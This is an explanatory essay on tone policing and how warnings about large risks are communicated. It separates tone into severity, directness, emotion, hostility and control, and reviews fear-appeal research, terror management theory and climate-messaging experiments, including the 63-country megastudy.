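# Tone policing and the communication of urgent risks

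## What tone is, and what counts as policing it

Tone policing is the practice of shifting a discussion from what someone says to how they say it, and refusing to continue until their manner changes. The term arose in arguments about racism and sexism, but people who warn the public about large dangers encounter it too. Climate scientists, campaigners against nuclear weapons and researchers who think artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone are all told that their tone is too harsh or too frightening to persuade. That complaint can be a way of not listening or a correct prediction of how an audience will react. Telling which requires first defining "tone", because the word covers several things that can vary independently.

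Suppose a climate scientist writes to a city newspaper, "If the world goes on burning coal, oil and gas at today's rate, heat will kill about three hundred people a year in this city by 2060." (The city and the figure are imaginary.) The scientist could change the letter in five ways.

| What changes | The letter after the change |
|---|---|
| Severity: how bad the danger is | "Heat will kill thousands a year here, and everyone who can afford to leave will leave." |
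| Directness: how plainly the writer states it | "On some scenarios, present trends may not be without consequences for summer mortality." |
| Emotion: what feeling the writer shows | "I am raising two children here, and these figures frighten me." |
| Hostility: whether the writer attacks anyone | "The cowards on the city council have known this for years." |
| Control: whether the writer orders or shames the reader | "You must give up your car this year. No decent person could refuse." |

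Severity differs from the other entries in the table because the number of deaths is part of what the letter claims. It still belongs there, because people who call a warning "alarmist" are very often objecting to its severity, and because a writer with a fixed set of facts still chooses whether to lead with the worst case or the most likely one. But a critic who asks for less severity may be asking the scientist to say something different, possibly something false, which is a much bigger request than asking for gentler wording.

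The letter as first written is blunt, in that it states a grave claim without softening it. It contains no insult, order or display of feeling. In disputes about "blunt" messaging, people tend to lose this distinction and use the word for a letter that has all of these. Even people who have thought about tone can mistake a difference in content for a difference in tone. Saying that a book "sucks" is a more severe verdict than saying it "was flawed", because a flawed book can still be very good. The historian and blogger Richard Carrier, who thinks most criticism of tone is a dodge, overlooks this when he holds that the two have exactly the same content, one in a harsh dialect and the other in a polite one.

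Mild wording can also pressure a listener. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, urges people who share that fear to state it without shame, because listeners pick up on the shame and respond to it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy noted that such directness has little to do with controlling the listener, since "Well we can all agree" sounds mild but leaves no room to disagree, while a plain statement of belief leaves the listener free to reject it.

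Experiments also combine these components, which limits what they can show. Chu, Yuan and Liu (2021), in *Call them COVIDiots*, tested an "aggressive style" on 464 people reading about COVID-19, defined as intense language combined with disrespect and an attack on a person or group. Readers who felt close to the writer took the aggression as a sign that the risk was urgent and severe, and became more willing to comply. Readers who felt distant liked the writer less. These findings are useful to someone considering insulting the public, but they are poor evidence about a calm letter predicting three hundred deaths, because the experiment cannot show whether the strong words or the personal attack caused the effects.

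Even when a researcher changes only the emotion in a message, the audience may also find the message more controlling. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025) showed Swiss residents appeals to cut car emissions in which the words stayed the same and the same man looked either angry or happy. The angry face made people feel more strongly that the campaign threatened their freedom to choose.

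Emotion is also hard to separate from severity. *Narratives of hope and concern* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) came closer than most studies to doing so. It gave 882 Americans a blog post by a fictional climate scientist, Professor Wilson, and varied the sentences about his feelings. He was "extremely scared" in one version, "confident that we can mitigate the dangerous impacts" in another, and only raised the question in a neutral one. But the scared Wilson also expected the necessary change to be "immensely challenging", while the confident one expected success, so the forecast changed along with the emotion. This may be unavoidable, since fear and hope are usually about the future.

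### Policing, advice and rules

The philosopher Alice MacLachlan, in the APA Blog's *Tone-Policing and the Assertion of Authority*, describes tone policing as "an argumentative move sideways and then a stall". The critic shifts attention from what the speaker said to how they said it, then says the conversation cannot continue until the speaker changes their tone and, often, apologizes. A typical line is "I'm not going to listen if you're going to yell". MacLachlan's best example comes from Audre Lorde's essay "The Uses of Anger", in which a white woman at a conference asks Lorde to say how she feels but adds, "don't say it too harshly or I cannot hear you."

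Dictionary definitions of tone policing tend not to require that the listener stop engaging. Under the Oxford definition, which University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Inclusive Language Series* (2023) quotes, it is enough to criticise the angry or emotional manner of a point "rather than addressing the substance". The stricter definition, which does require that the listener stop engaging, suits warnings better. People who raise alarms get a great deal of comment on their manner from people who are still listening, and these listeners should not be grouped with those who have stopped.

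Advice on style differs from tone policing. MacLachlan mentions telling a colleague that jokes don't suit a funeral address, and training crisis workers to adjust their voices. In such cases the adviser appeals to the needs of the mourners or the caller rather than their own comfort, whereas the policer, on MacLachlan's account, claims authority over the conversation without justification. In the case of the heat letter, an editor who writes "lead with the hospital figures, readers know the hospital" is giving advice, while a council member who says "I'll discuss cooling centres when you stop scaring people" is policing tone.

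Rules for a discussion are a little harder to classify, because a chair who enforces them does cut speakers off. "Three minutes each and no insults" is a reasonable rule because it binds everyone, everyone knew it beforehand, and the scientist can obey it without dropping the claim. A rule against "frightening language" at a meeting about heat deaths would fail that last test. In *How to Disagree*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) defends a demanding set of norms known as the Rapoport Rules, under which people state the other side's argument vividly and charitably, and stress what they accept in it and have learned from it. He argues only for a presumption in their favour, mainly in academic and legal writing, and grants that some audiences enjoy and believe arguments that "slash and burn".

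MacLachlan lists "You'll catch more flies with honey than vinegar" among the typical cases of tone policing, though in form it is advice about persuasion. Whether it counts as tone policing depends on what the person does next. If they go on to address the argument, they have given advice, good or bad. But if they say that other people would listen to a politer speaker and don't listen themselves, they are stalling and blaming other people for it.

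It can be hard to tell whether a reply is tone policing without seeing what it answers. For *Constructing a Linguistic Classifier of Tone Policing*, Ray-Avalani collected about a thousand Twitter replies whose wording suggested a comment on someone's tone ("you should be more civil", "why are you so angry"). To count as policing, a reply had to criticise the manner of the earlier tweet and dismiss its content mainly for that reason. Read alone, 440 of the replies were too ambiguous to classify. Once the annotator could see the tweet that each reply answered, only 77 were. Clear cases of tone policing rose from 271 to 314, while replies that were not tone policing rose from 336 to 656, so most of the ambiguous replies turned out not to be tone policing. These figures are rough, because one person did most of the labelling.

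Activists noticed early that people could be falsely accused of tone policing. In 2014 the blogger battymamzelle, in *A Refresher Course On Tone Policing*, was already criticizing people for using the term as "a blanket defense against people who disagree with you", so Dictionary.com's date of 2015–20 for its first record is too late. A 2015 comic on the activist website Everyday Feminism brought the idea to many more readers, and in 2018 Ijeoma Oluo's book *So You Want to Talk About Race* gave a definition that both MacLachlan and Ray-Avalani quote. Her definition concerns conversations about oppression, in which the person policing tone is usually the more privileged one. Someone who warns about the climate or AI may be a student blocking a road, but may also be a professor or run an institute, so the same imbalance of power does not always apply.

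The logical point does carry over. In *How to Disagree*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2008) ranks replies to an argument from name-calling at the bottom to refutation of the central point at the top, and puts responses to tone third from the bottom. He writes that a flippant author who is correct is better than a grave one who is wrong. The heat letter's forecast of deaths rests on a premise about emissions, a premise about what heat does to people, and an inference from the two. Adding the word "cowards" changes none of these. A reader who rejects the forecast because of the insult has made a mistake, even if the insult was inexcusable.

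The insult does add a new claim, that the council knew and was too timid to act. That claim may be false, and anyone may contest it on its merits. Carrier similarly observes that what is wrong with personal abuse is usually what it asserts. Tone is not a reason to reject a premise or an inference, but it can be evidence about the speaker, which matters to a reader who cannot check the figures and has to decide whom to believe.

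### What a message can change

Whether a tone "works" depends on what the researcher measures. Six common choices are belief that the danger is real, worry about it, support for policies against it, action that requires some sacrifice, sharing, and salience. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important. It differs from worry because a person can be quite worried about heat deaths and still name rent when a pollster asks for the country's biggest problem.

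These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a megastudy, one large experiment that tests many messages at once against a shared control group, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared eleven interventions on four outcomes:

- belief, with items like "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity"
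- policy support, with items like "I support raising carbon taxes"
- willingness to post a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media
- a dull task of screening numbers, in which each completed page, up to eight, paid for a real tree

The intervention designed to induce negative emotion raised sharing more than any other. It also appeared to reduce tree planting.

Part of the explanation is that agreeing to share a post takes almost no effort, while the tree-planting task took time and patience. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for that time, some of the negative effects remained, so fatigue probably doesn't fully explain them. Another part is that belief in climate change already averaged about 86 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a message could not raise it much.

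A text can also change readers' feelings more easily than their opinions, which rest on years of politics and experience. Professor Wilson's frightened post was more emotionally intense to read, but it did not raise readers' sense of risk or their willingness to act. *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026) reports a similar result for gun control. Text about individual cases stirred more negative emotion than text about general trends, yet average support for gun control was 4.11 and 4.06 respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce. The analysis did find that the text affected support indirectly, through emotion, but the effect was 0.013 of a point.

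Researchers report such changes in two main units. One is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. In van Eck and van der Meer's experiment, readers of the pessimistic post rated its emotional intensity at 4.55 on a seven-point scale, and readers of the neutral post rated theirs at 3.87. The standard deviation was about 1.7, so the difference of 0.68 points was 0.4 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the pessimistic post would give the higher rating about 61 times in 100. The difference in perceived risk, 4.86 against 4.76, was about 0.06 standard deviations and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

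The other unit is the percentage point, which suits yes-or-no outcomes. The negative-emotion message raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points. If 50 people in every 100 would have shared without it, about 62 would share after it, which is a rise of 12 percentage points but 24 percent. Vlasceanu and colleagues report their largest effect on belief as 2.3%, but this is the average movement along the 0-to-100 scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. To compare the units roughly, a yes-or-no answer that splits people evenly has a standard deviation of 50 points, so 12 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

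Under the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that Cohen himself called these thresholds arbitrary. A small effect that recurs often can add up to more than a large but rare one. The primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a programme that reliably lowers suicide rates with an effect of only 0.1.

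## How fear persuades and when it fails

The idea that a message can be too frightening to work goes back at least to 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three illustrated talks on tooth decay. The students who heard the mildest talk changed their habits most, and those who saw pictures of diseased mouths changed least. Later experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing a threat to the audience, often found that stronger fear worked better. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain the conflicting results, and people who argue about alarming messages still mostly use its terms.

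According to the model, someone who receives a warning first judges how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial, they give the message no more thought. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear makes them consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

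What they do next depends on how efficacy compares with threat. People who think they can deal with the danger focus on it and act, which Witte called danger control. People who think the danger is beyond them manage their fear instead, by denying the risk, avoiding the subject or deciding that the person warning them is manipulating them. Witte called this fear control. She took the distinction and both terms from an earlier model by the psychologist Howard Leventhal.

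Suppose the scientist who wrote to the newspaper about three hundred heat deaths a year adds that old people living alone on top floors are already dying in hot summers. A widow of 74 who lives alone on a top floor reads the letter. It describes a severe harm to which she is plainly susceptible. But she can't afford air conditioning and has nowhere else to live, and the letter offers no other remedy. The model predicts that she will dismiss the warning, saying that she has lived through plenty of hot summers. It also predicts that a more frightening letter would make her more dismissive, because she would have more fear to manage and still no way to reduce the danger.

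Now suppose the letter continues, "A few hours a day in a cool room lowers the risk. The library on Mill Street stays open until ten all summer, and a volunteer will drive you there." The first sentence addresses response efficacy and the second self-efficacy. If she believes both, the model predicts that fear will lead her to go to the library, and that a more frightening letter would make her more likely to go. In the earlier case, the same increase in threat should do harm.

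The model is easy to apply after the fact, which is a weakness. If a frightening campaign fails, its designers can always say that the audience had low efficacy. To test the model, researchers have to measure or manipulate efficacy separately from threat, which many studies of fear appeals haven't done.

### The dispute over the experiments

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis of the evidence, statistically combined results from 248 samples in 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none, and averaged whatever each study had measured of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals moved people towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect by Cohen's convention.

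The messages had a much larger effect on fear, which rose by one standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two versions of the claim about efficacy. The strong version is that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement backfires, and the weak version is that it works less well. Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43 and messages without one 0.21, which supports the weak version over the strong one. The researchers found that fear appeals did not reliably backfire for any type of message, behaviour or audience they compared.

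That finding is based on averages across groups of studies, and individual studies varied far more than chance would explain. In one experiment on bulimia, for example, the fear appeal had an effect of −0.60 when efficacy was low and 1.40 when it was high, with 22 people in each comparison.

The meta-analysis also bears on the complaint that a message is too frightening. In 21 samples, researchers had compared a highly frightening message with a moderately frightening one. On average the two were equally effective, though the estimate is imprecise enough that the more frightening message could be modestly better or worse.

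Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a gloomier conclusion by including far fewer studies. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, and found six. In these, more threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and more efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (by 0.71). This is close to what Witte's model predicts, except that threat under low efficacy had no detectable effect rather than a harmful one.

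Peters explained the reasoning on the blog Sciencer (2016). If you warn people about undercooked chicken, they will probably listen, because cooking it for longer is easy. Quitting smoking is very hard, so a smoker who hears a warning protects their self-image instead, perhaps by mentioning a grandmother who has smoked two packs a day for forty years and is still healthy. Peters thinks threatening people who doubt they can change "might even backfire".

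Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued that confronting people with the harm they risk changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". Malouff's reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour* (2018), reduces their case to two premises: no convincing experiment shows that a fear appeal changes health behaviour in people with low self-efficacy, and smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both are true, pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packs shouldn't reduce smoking.

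Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) argued in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* that pictorial warnings lead more smokers to quit. In a four-week trial that Brewer had led with American smokers, 40 percent of those with pictorial warnings on their packs tried to quit, against 34 percent of those with text warnings only. The gain was modest, and attempts to quit often fail, but there should have been no gain if Kok's argument were right. A defender of that argument could say that the pictures worked mainly through disgust, or just by getting noticed, rather than through fear.

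Both camps accept that frightening messages work best on people who believe they can act. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because they mean different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement, while the theory is about what the audience believes. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus may already know that the vaccine works and where to get it, even if the leaflet mentions neither. The 0.21 therefore shows that fear appeals without reassurance usually do some good. It is much weaker evidence about people who are convinced that nothing they do will help, who matter most when the danger is a global catastrophe.

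They also disagree about which outcomes count. Attitudes and intentions are easier to change than behaviour, and researchers measure them far more often. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and adding a fear appeal to its flipchart about tetanus made no difference to whether they did. But Peters's strict criteria left only six studies, which are very few to support a general rule. When Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at behaviour alone, messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility still had a clear positive effect.

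Peters also objects that an average effect showing fear works better than a neutral message, or no message, doesn't show that it works better than the alternatives. He points to a list of 99 methods for changing behaviour. If smokers already know the risk but lack the skills to quit, a campaign could spend its money teaching those skills.

Later work complicates the standard advice to add efficacy information to fear appeals. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of efficacy information in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals were more effective when they included information that the recommended response works. Information about people's ability to carry it out made no detectable difference, although Witte's model treats both beliefs as necessary. For the widow, this suggests that the scientist should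 first convince her that a cool room would protect her.

An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, classified studies by whether people's beliefs had actually changed. Warnings that raised both self-efficacy and response efficacy had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised response efficacy alone. These figures come from only seven and eight studies respectively. It may be that self-efficacy matters a great deal and that a sentence telling people they can do something rarely convinces them.

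### When the audience is already afraid

Most of these studies measure whether fear produces compliance, but not how it harms the people who feel it. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment from early in the pandemic that measured both in 15,929 people across 84 countries. Everyone read the same health recommendations, framed either as a loss ("If you do not practice these steps, you can endanger yourself and others") or as a gain ("If you practice these steps, you can protect yourself and others").

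The loss frame made people more anxious but had little or no effect on their intention to follow the recommendations, their support for policies against the virus or their interest in learning more. Dorison and colleagues found the same across three wordings of the frames and 560 ways of processing and analysing the data.

This result fits poorly with the extended parallel process model. Both groups read about protective steps that most people could take, so the more threatening version should have worked better. The most likely explanation is that the wording barely changed how serious the threat seemed, because the news was already full of death counts. A single rephrased sentence is also a much milder fear appeal than a picture of a diseased lung. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the earlier meta-analyses, but it does show that more threatening wording can distress an already frightened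 public without any benefit.

### A danger nobody can avert alone

The COVID-19 recommendations at least gave each reader something useful to do, but an ordinary citizen who is afraid of nuclear war has no equivalent of washing their hands. Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti took up this problem in "Scared stiff – or scared into action", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 1986. Antinuclear activists tended to read the public's silence as ignorance or indifference, and responded with vivid accounts of what a bomb would do to the audience's own city. Sandman and Valenti argued that many silent people were already terrified and had shut the subject out, which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called psychic numbing. They thought that frightening these people further would only numb them more, and that they needed hope and something to do.

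In Witte's terms, the activists were raising the threat for people who were already in fear control. The essay draws on persuasion research and experience of the movement, but Sandman and Valenti did not test their advice on audiences.

The nearest thing to a test came a little over two years before the essay, on 20 November 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*. In the film, Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City, and the survivors in a nearby college town sicken and die. About 100 million people watched. The film presented the threat as severe, and its ordinary Midwestern characters made viewers seem susceptible to it. It closed with a caption stating that a real nuclear strike would probably be worse, and it gave viewers no specific action to take. Both supporters and opponents of President Reagan's arms policy expected the film to turn the public against him.

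The social psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak questioned people before and after the broadcast and found no great shift in opinion on arms policy, though the film left viewers thinking more about nuclear war and less hopeful about surviving one. Such before-and-after studies are weaker evidence than experiments, because people chose whether to watch, and weeks of publicity had reached those who didn't.

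Fear control could explain this result, but a simpler explanation could be that almost everyone already thought nuclear war would be terrible and disagreed about how to prevent it. A supporter of disarmament and a supporter of new missiles could both watch Kansas City burn and feel that it supported their position. Reagan saw the film before the public did and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He had more power to act on the danger than any other viewer, but the film didn't show which policy would reduce it.

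There are other reasons to doubt that results on smoking or vaccination carry over to dangers like this one. A vaccine protects the person who gets it whatever anyone else does, but one voter's support for a treaty changes almost nothing unless millions of others agree and governments act. In such cases, efficacy has to include collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed together.

Collective efficacy can be harder to instil than confidence in a vaccine. In *Threatening Messages in Climate Change Communication*, Scharks (2016) names collective efficacy and the sense that the danger is far away as factors that distinguish climate change from personal health threats. When he added a collective-efficacy message to frightening climate advertisements, right-leaning Americans became less supportive of climate policy. He doesn't establish why, but "we can solve this together" may sound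 more like an invitation to join a political side than "this vaccine works" usually does.

Denial also does the individual less harm when the danger is collective. A smoker who refuses to think about cancer raises their own chance of dying from it, but someone who refuses to think about nuclear war is practically as safe as before and worries less, so they have little reason to stop.

The effect of a fear appeal also depends on the action it recommends. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when they recommended something people must keep doing. Most political work is ongoing. A campaigner might do better to ask a frightened audience for one phone call to a legislator than for years of involvement, but this is an extrapolation, since studies that recommend one-off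 actions may differ from the others in other ways.

The meta-analysis contains little direct evidence on the question. Only 13 of its 248 samples concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the margin of error extends from almost zero to 0.45. More than half of the 248 samples consisted of university students, among whom the average effect was 0.34. It was 0.14 in samples of the general population, the audience that someone warning of a catastrophe usually wants to reach.

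One experiment in the collection did vary who was in danger. In 1965 Powell gave men messages that threatened the listener himself, his family or the nation. The more frightening version backfired when the threat was to the listener (−0.52), worked well when it was to his family (0.84) and had almost no effect when it was to the nation (0.01). Each comparison involved fewer than thirty men, so the evidence is weak, but the experiment is worth repeating.

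### Whether talk of death makes people stop listening

Unlike warnings about dental hygiene, warnings about nuclear war and other catastrophes bring up death. Terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, holds that people manage their fear of death by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. Critics of warnings about extinction, including extinction from AI, sometimes cite the theory to argue that the warnings are self-defeating.

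The theory distinguishes two kinds of defence. Right after a reminder of death, people try to stop thinking about it, for instance by disputing the risk. Later, when death is no longer on their minds, they try to strengthen their self-esteem and pursue long-term goals. A warning that mentions death should therefore work poorly at first and better after a delay. It should also work poorly if following it means giving up something that makes people feel good about themselves, such as a tan.

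Tannenbaum and colleagues could test these predictions because 89 of their 248 samples had seen a message containing the word "death". They judged that none of the predictions had support, but their figures fit the theory better than that verdict suggests. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. When they waited more than two weeks, the averages were 0.35 and 0.46. Messages that mentioned death and also asked people to give up a source of self-esteem averaged −0.11, the only negative average for any message type in the analysis, though it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

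Tannenbaum and colleagues dismissed such differences because the margins of error overlapped. This standard is strict, since two averages can differ reliably even when their margins overlap slightly. The same-day gap between 0.16 and 0.34 is more than twice its standard error, and many researchers would count it as significant.

So mentioning death may make a warning less effective at first. But these comparisons are between different studies, and messages that mention death may tend to concern habits that are harder to change. The effect of 0.16 is also still positive, which means that people who had just read about death moved, on average, towards what the message recommended. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they dismiss such warnings.

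The theory's own experiments have fared worse. In a typical one, participants write about either their own death or a neutral subject such as watching television, then rate an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. In the original studies, writing about death made people favour the patriotic author more strongly. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues found a fairly large average effect across 277 experiments on thinking about death.

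Then in 2022 Klein and colleagues published Many Labs 4, which repeated one of the classic experiments in 17 laboratories with 1,550 people. They found no effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that Klein's team had departed from its plan by including laboratories with too few participants, and that an effect appeared in the laboratories that had recruited enough people and used the expert advice. Klein's team thought that either the original finding was false or nobody yet understood the conditions that produce the effect.

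Even if the effect is real, it concerns how people judge a critic of their country after thinking about death. It doesn't establish that they will ignore someone who warns them of a catastrophe. The studies that tested warnings directly found that warnings mentioning death still persuaded people, though perhaps less at first.

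## Alarm and hope in climate messages

In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", an essay by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about what climate change could do by the end of the century if people went on as they were. He deliberately described the worst cases, including heat that a human body cannot survive, failing harvests, unbreathable air and war. He thought even well-informed readers were not alarmed enough, partly because climate scientists were so wary of seeming alarmist that they rarely described the outcomes they feared most. The essay became the most-read article in the magazine's history. In 2019 Wallace-Wells expanded it into a book and argued in the *New York Times* that it was time to panic.

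The climate scientist Michael Mann objected to Wallace-Wells's essay within days, first on Facebook and then, with two co-authors, in the *Washington Post*, under a headline that called doomsday scenarios as harmful as denial. He thought Wallace-Wells had got some of the science wrong, for instance by exaggerating the danger that thawing permafrost will suddenly release large amounts of methane. He also thought that such essays make the problem look unsolvable, which leads people to stop trying to solve it.

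The complaint about methane concerns severity, and climate scientists can settle it by checking the evidence. The complaint about giving up is a prediction about how readers will react, which depends on what they take the message to be. "Heat will kill three hundred people a year here if the world goes on burning coal" is alarming but implies that the deaths can be prevented, while "Heat will kill three hundred people a year here whatever we do" implies that they can't. Wallace-Wells was describing a future without serious action, so his essay was closer to the first message. Mann feared that readers would come away with the second.

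### Dire warnings and belief in a fair world

A much-cited pair of experiments supports critics of alarming climate messages. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. Climate change will hurt children who did nothing to cause it, which conflicts with the belief that people generally get what they deserve. Someone confident in that belief can escape the conflict by doubting that the planet is warming.

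Feinberg and Willer gave 97 Berkeley undergraduates a news article that began with findings from the United Nations climate panel. For half the students, the ending warned of apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half it described possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. The hopeful ending made students with that strong belief less sceptical.

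In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", which should temporarily strengthen belief in a just world, and the rest got sentences with the opposite message. Everyone then watched two advertisements by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. One showed a train speeding towards a small girl, and the other showed anxious children imitating a ticking clock while describing disasters. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that the people who had unscrambled the reassuring sentences were afterwards 29 percent more sceptical than the others and 21 percent less willing to reduce their own emissions.

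Neither experiment shows that a milder warning would have worked better. In the first, the two articles opened with the same findings and differed in whether they went on to describe disaster or a solution. In the second, all participants watched the same frightening advertisements.

The groups were also small, with about 48 people in each in the first experiment and about 22 in the second. Groups of 48 give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations, and groups of 22 give them the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.86. Messages about climate change rarely have effects that large, and an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 would require about 175 people per group. A significant result from such a small experiment is therefore likely to be an overestimate or a fluke. Willer and Feinberg, the original researchers, called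 the 2011 studies "underpowered" for this reason in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people.

Some of the evidence for alarm is no stronger. An experiment published in 2018 found that a threatening appeal about climate change made people see more risk and feel readier for activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated it with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*. Those effects did not appear again, according to FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a public record of replications.

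Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, whose advertisements Feinberg and Willer had used, made a different objection when Kaplan asked him about the findings. He said that strong messages have a place in activating people who already agree. He added that the fund was trying to send a message to Congress, and that he would have taken the findings more seriously if he had been spending $50 million on changing sceptics' minds. An experiment that measures only scepticism can't show whether strong messages activate people who already agree.

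### The 63-country tournament

The megastudy by Vlasceanu and colleagues measured enough outcomes to test both Gaby's claim and Mann's. Between July 2022 and May 2023, 59,440 people took part, most of them from online survey panels. Each was randomly assigned either to one of eleven messages or exercises proposed by behavioural scientists or to a control group that read a literary passage.

| Intervention | What participants read or did | Trees planted, against the control group |
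|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion ("doom and gloom") | Read facts about the damage climate change does | Fewer |
| Psychological distance | Considered the consequences in their own region | Fewer |
| Letter to the future | Wrote to a child they knew about what they were doing to keep the planet liveable in 2055 | Fewer |
| Working together | Read about a social norm and an invitation to join in | Fewer |
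| Scientific consensus | Read that 99% of climate experts agree that humans are warming the planet | No gain, but more after adjusting for time |
| Moral foundations | Read appeals to values such as purity and loyalty | No gain, but more after adjusting for time |
| Changing norms | Read that more and more people care about the climate | No gain, but more after adjusting for time |
| Other people's concern | Learned how many people in their country are worried | No gain, but more after adjusting for time |
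| Patriotism | Read that protecting the environment protects their country's way of life | No gain, but more after adjusting for time |
| Future self | Imagined their own future and wrote to themselves from it | No gain |
| Effective collective action | Read about past campaigns that succeeded | No gain |

On average, the doom-and-gloom message did not change belief in climate change or support for climate policy. Its only clear average effects were a 12-point rise in willingness to share (plausible range 9.8 to 14.6) and a drop in tree planting.

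According to New York University's summary, *Psychology study unearths ways to bolster global climate awareness and climate action* (2024), the message did reduce support for climate policy among sceptics, whom the researchers defined as people with an initial belief below 35 on a scale of 0 to 100. This fits Mann's worry better than any other result in the tournament. But Vlasceanu and colleagues asked about belief only after the message, so they had to estimate what participants believed beforehand. The sample also included few sceptics, with an average belief of about 86, which makes any result about them less certain.

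Ordinary news coverage may be less likely to backfire. In a preregistered American experiment, sceptics who read real articles about climate change became significantly more concerned. Climate advocates had predicted no change, and sceptics had predicted that the articles would harden their views. The articles had less consistent effects on sceptics' support for policies and willingness to change their own behaviour.

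#### Why sharing rose and effort fell

The tournament's organisers offer an explanation in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*. Negative material does well on social media, and planting a tree can seem futile to someone who has just read how enormous the problem is.

Impatience probably explains part of the drop in planting, because the doom message took a long time and the planting task came at the end of the survey. The letter to a child and the invitation to work together also took a long time, and both reduced planting even though neither was gloomy, so a sense of futility is probably not the main reason for the drop.

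The rise in sharing and the drop in planting may also have occurred in different people. For example, after reading the grim facts, 12 people in every 100 might have posted who would not otherwise have done so. Those 12 might have planted as many trees as ever, while people who would have posted anyway got tired and stopped a page early. The averages would look the same as if each person had become more willing to post and less willing to work.

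The post itself was practical rather than gloomy. It said that giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60 percent. So people who had just read frightening facts became more willing to share something others could do, which is a better outcome than spreading fear.

The organisers conclude in their article that Wallace-Wells was right to write as he did, because such messages get people to share, and that Mann was right that doom can discourage action. This is arguably too generous to both. Wallace-Wells wanted people to become alarmed enough to demand drastic policies, but the message didn't increase support for policy. Mann was worried about people who conclude that it is too late, but the message listed harms without saying that nothing could be done.

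#### Bad news close to home

The intervention that raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on the 100-point scale, also gave people bad news. It addressed psychological distance by directing their attention to the fires, floods and heatwaves that climate change brings to their own region. It also worked on people with low initial belief, as did imagining one's future self and reading about successful campaigns. Since both this message and the doom message were grave, cheerfulness can't explain the difference between their effects. People may find a flood in the next valley easier to believe in than a threat to humanity. If so, the imaginary heat letter, which focuses on one city and gives a count of deaths, takes broadly the right approach.

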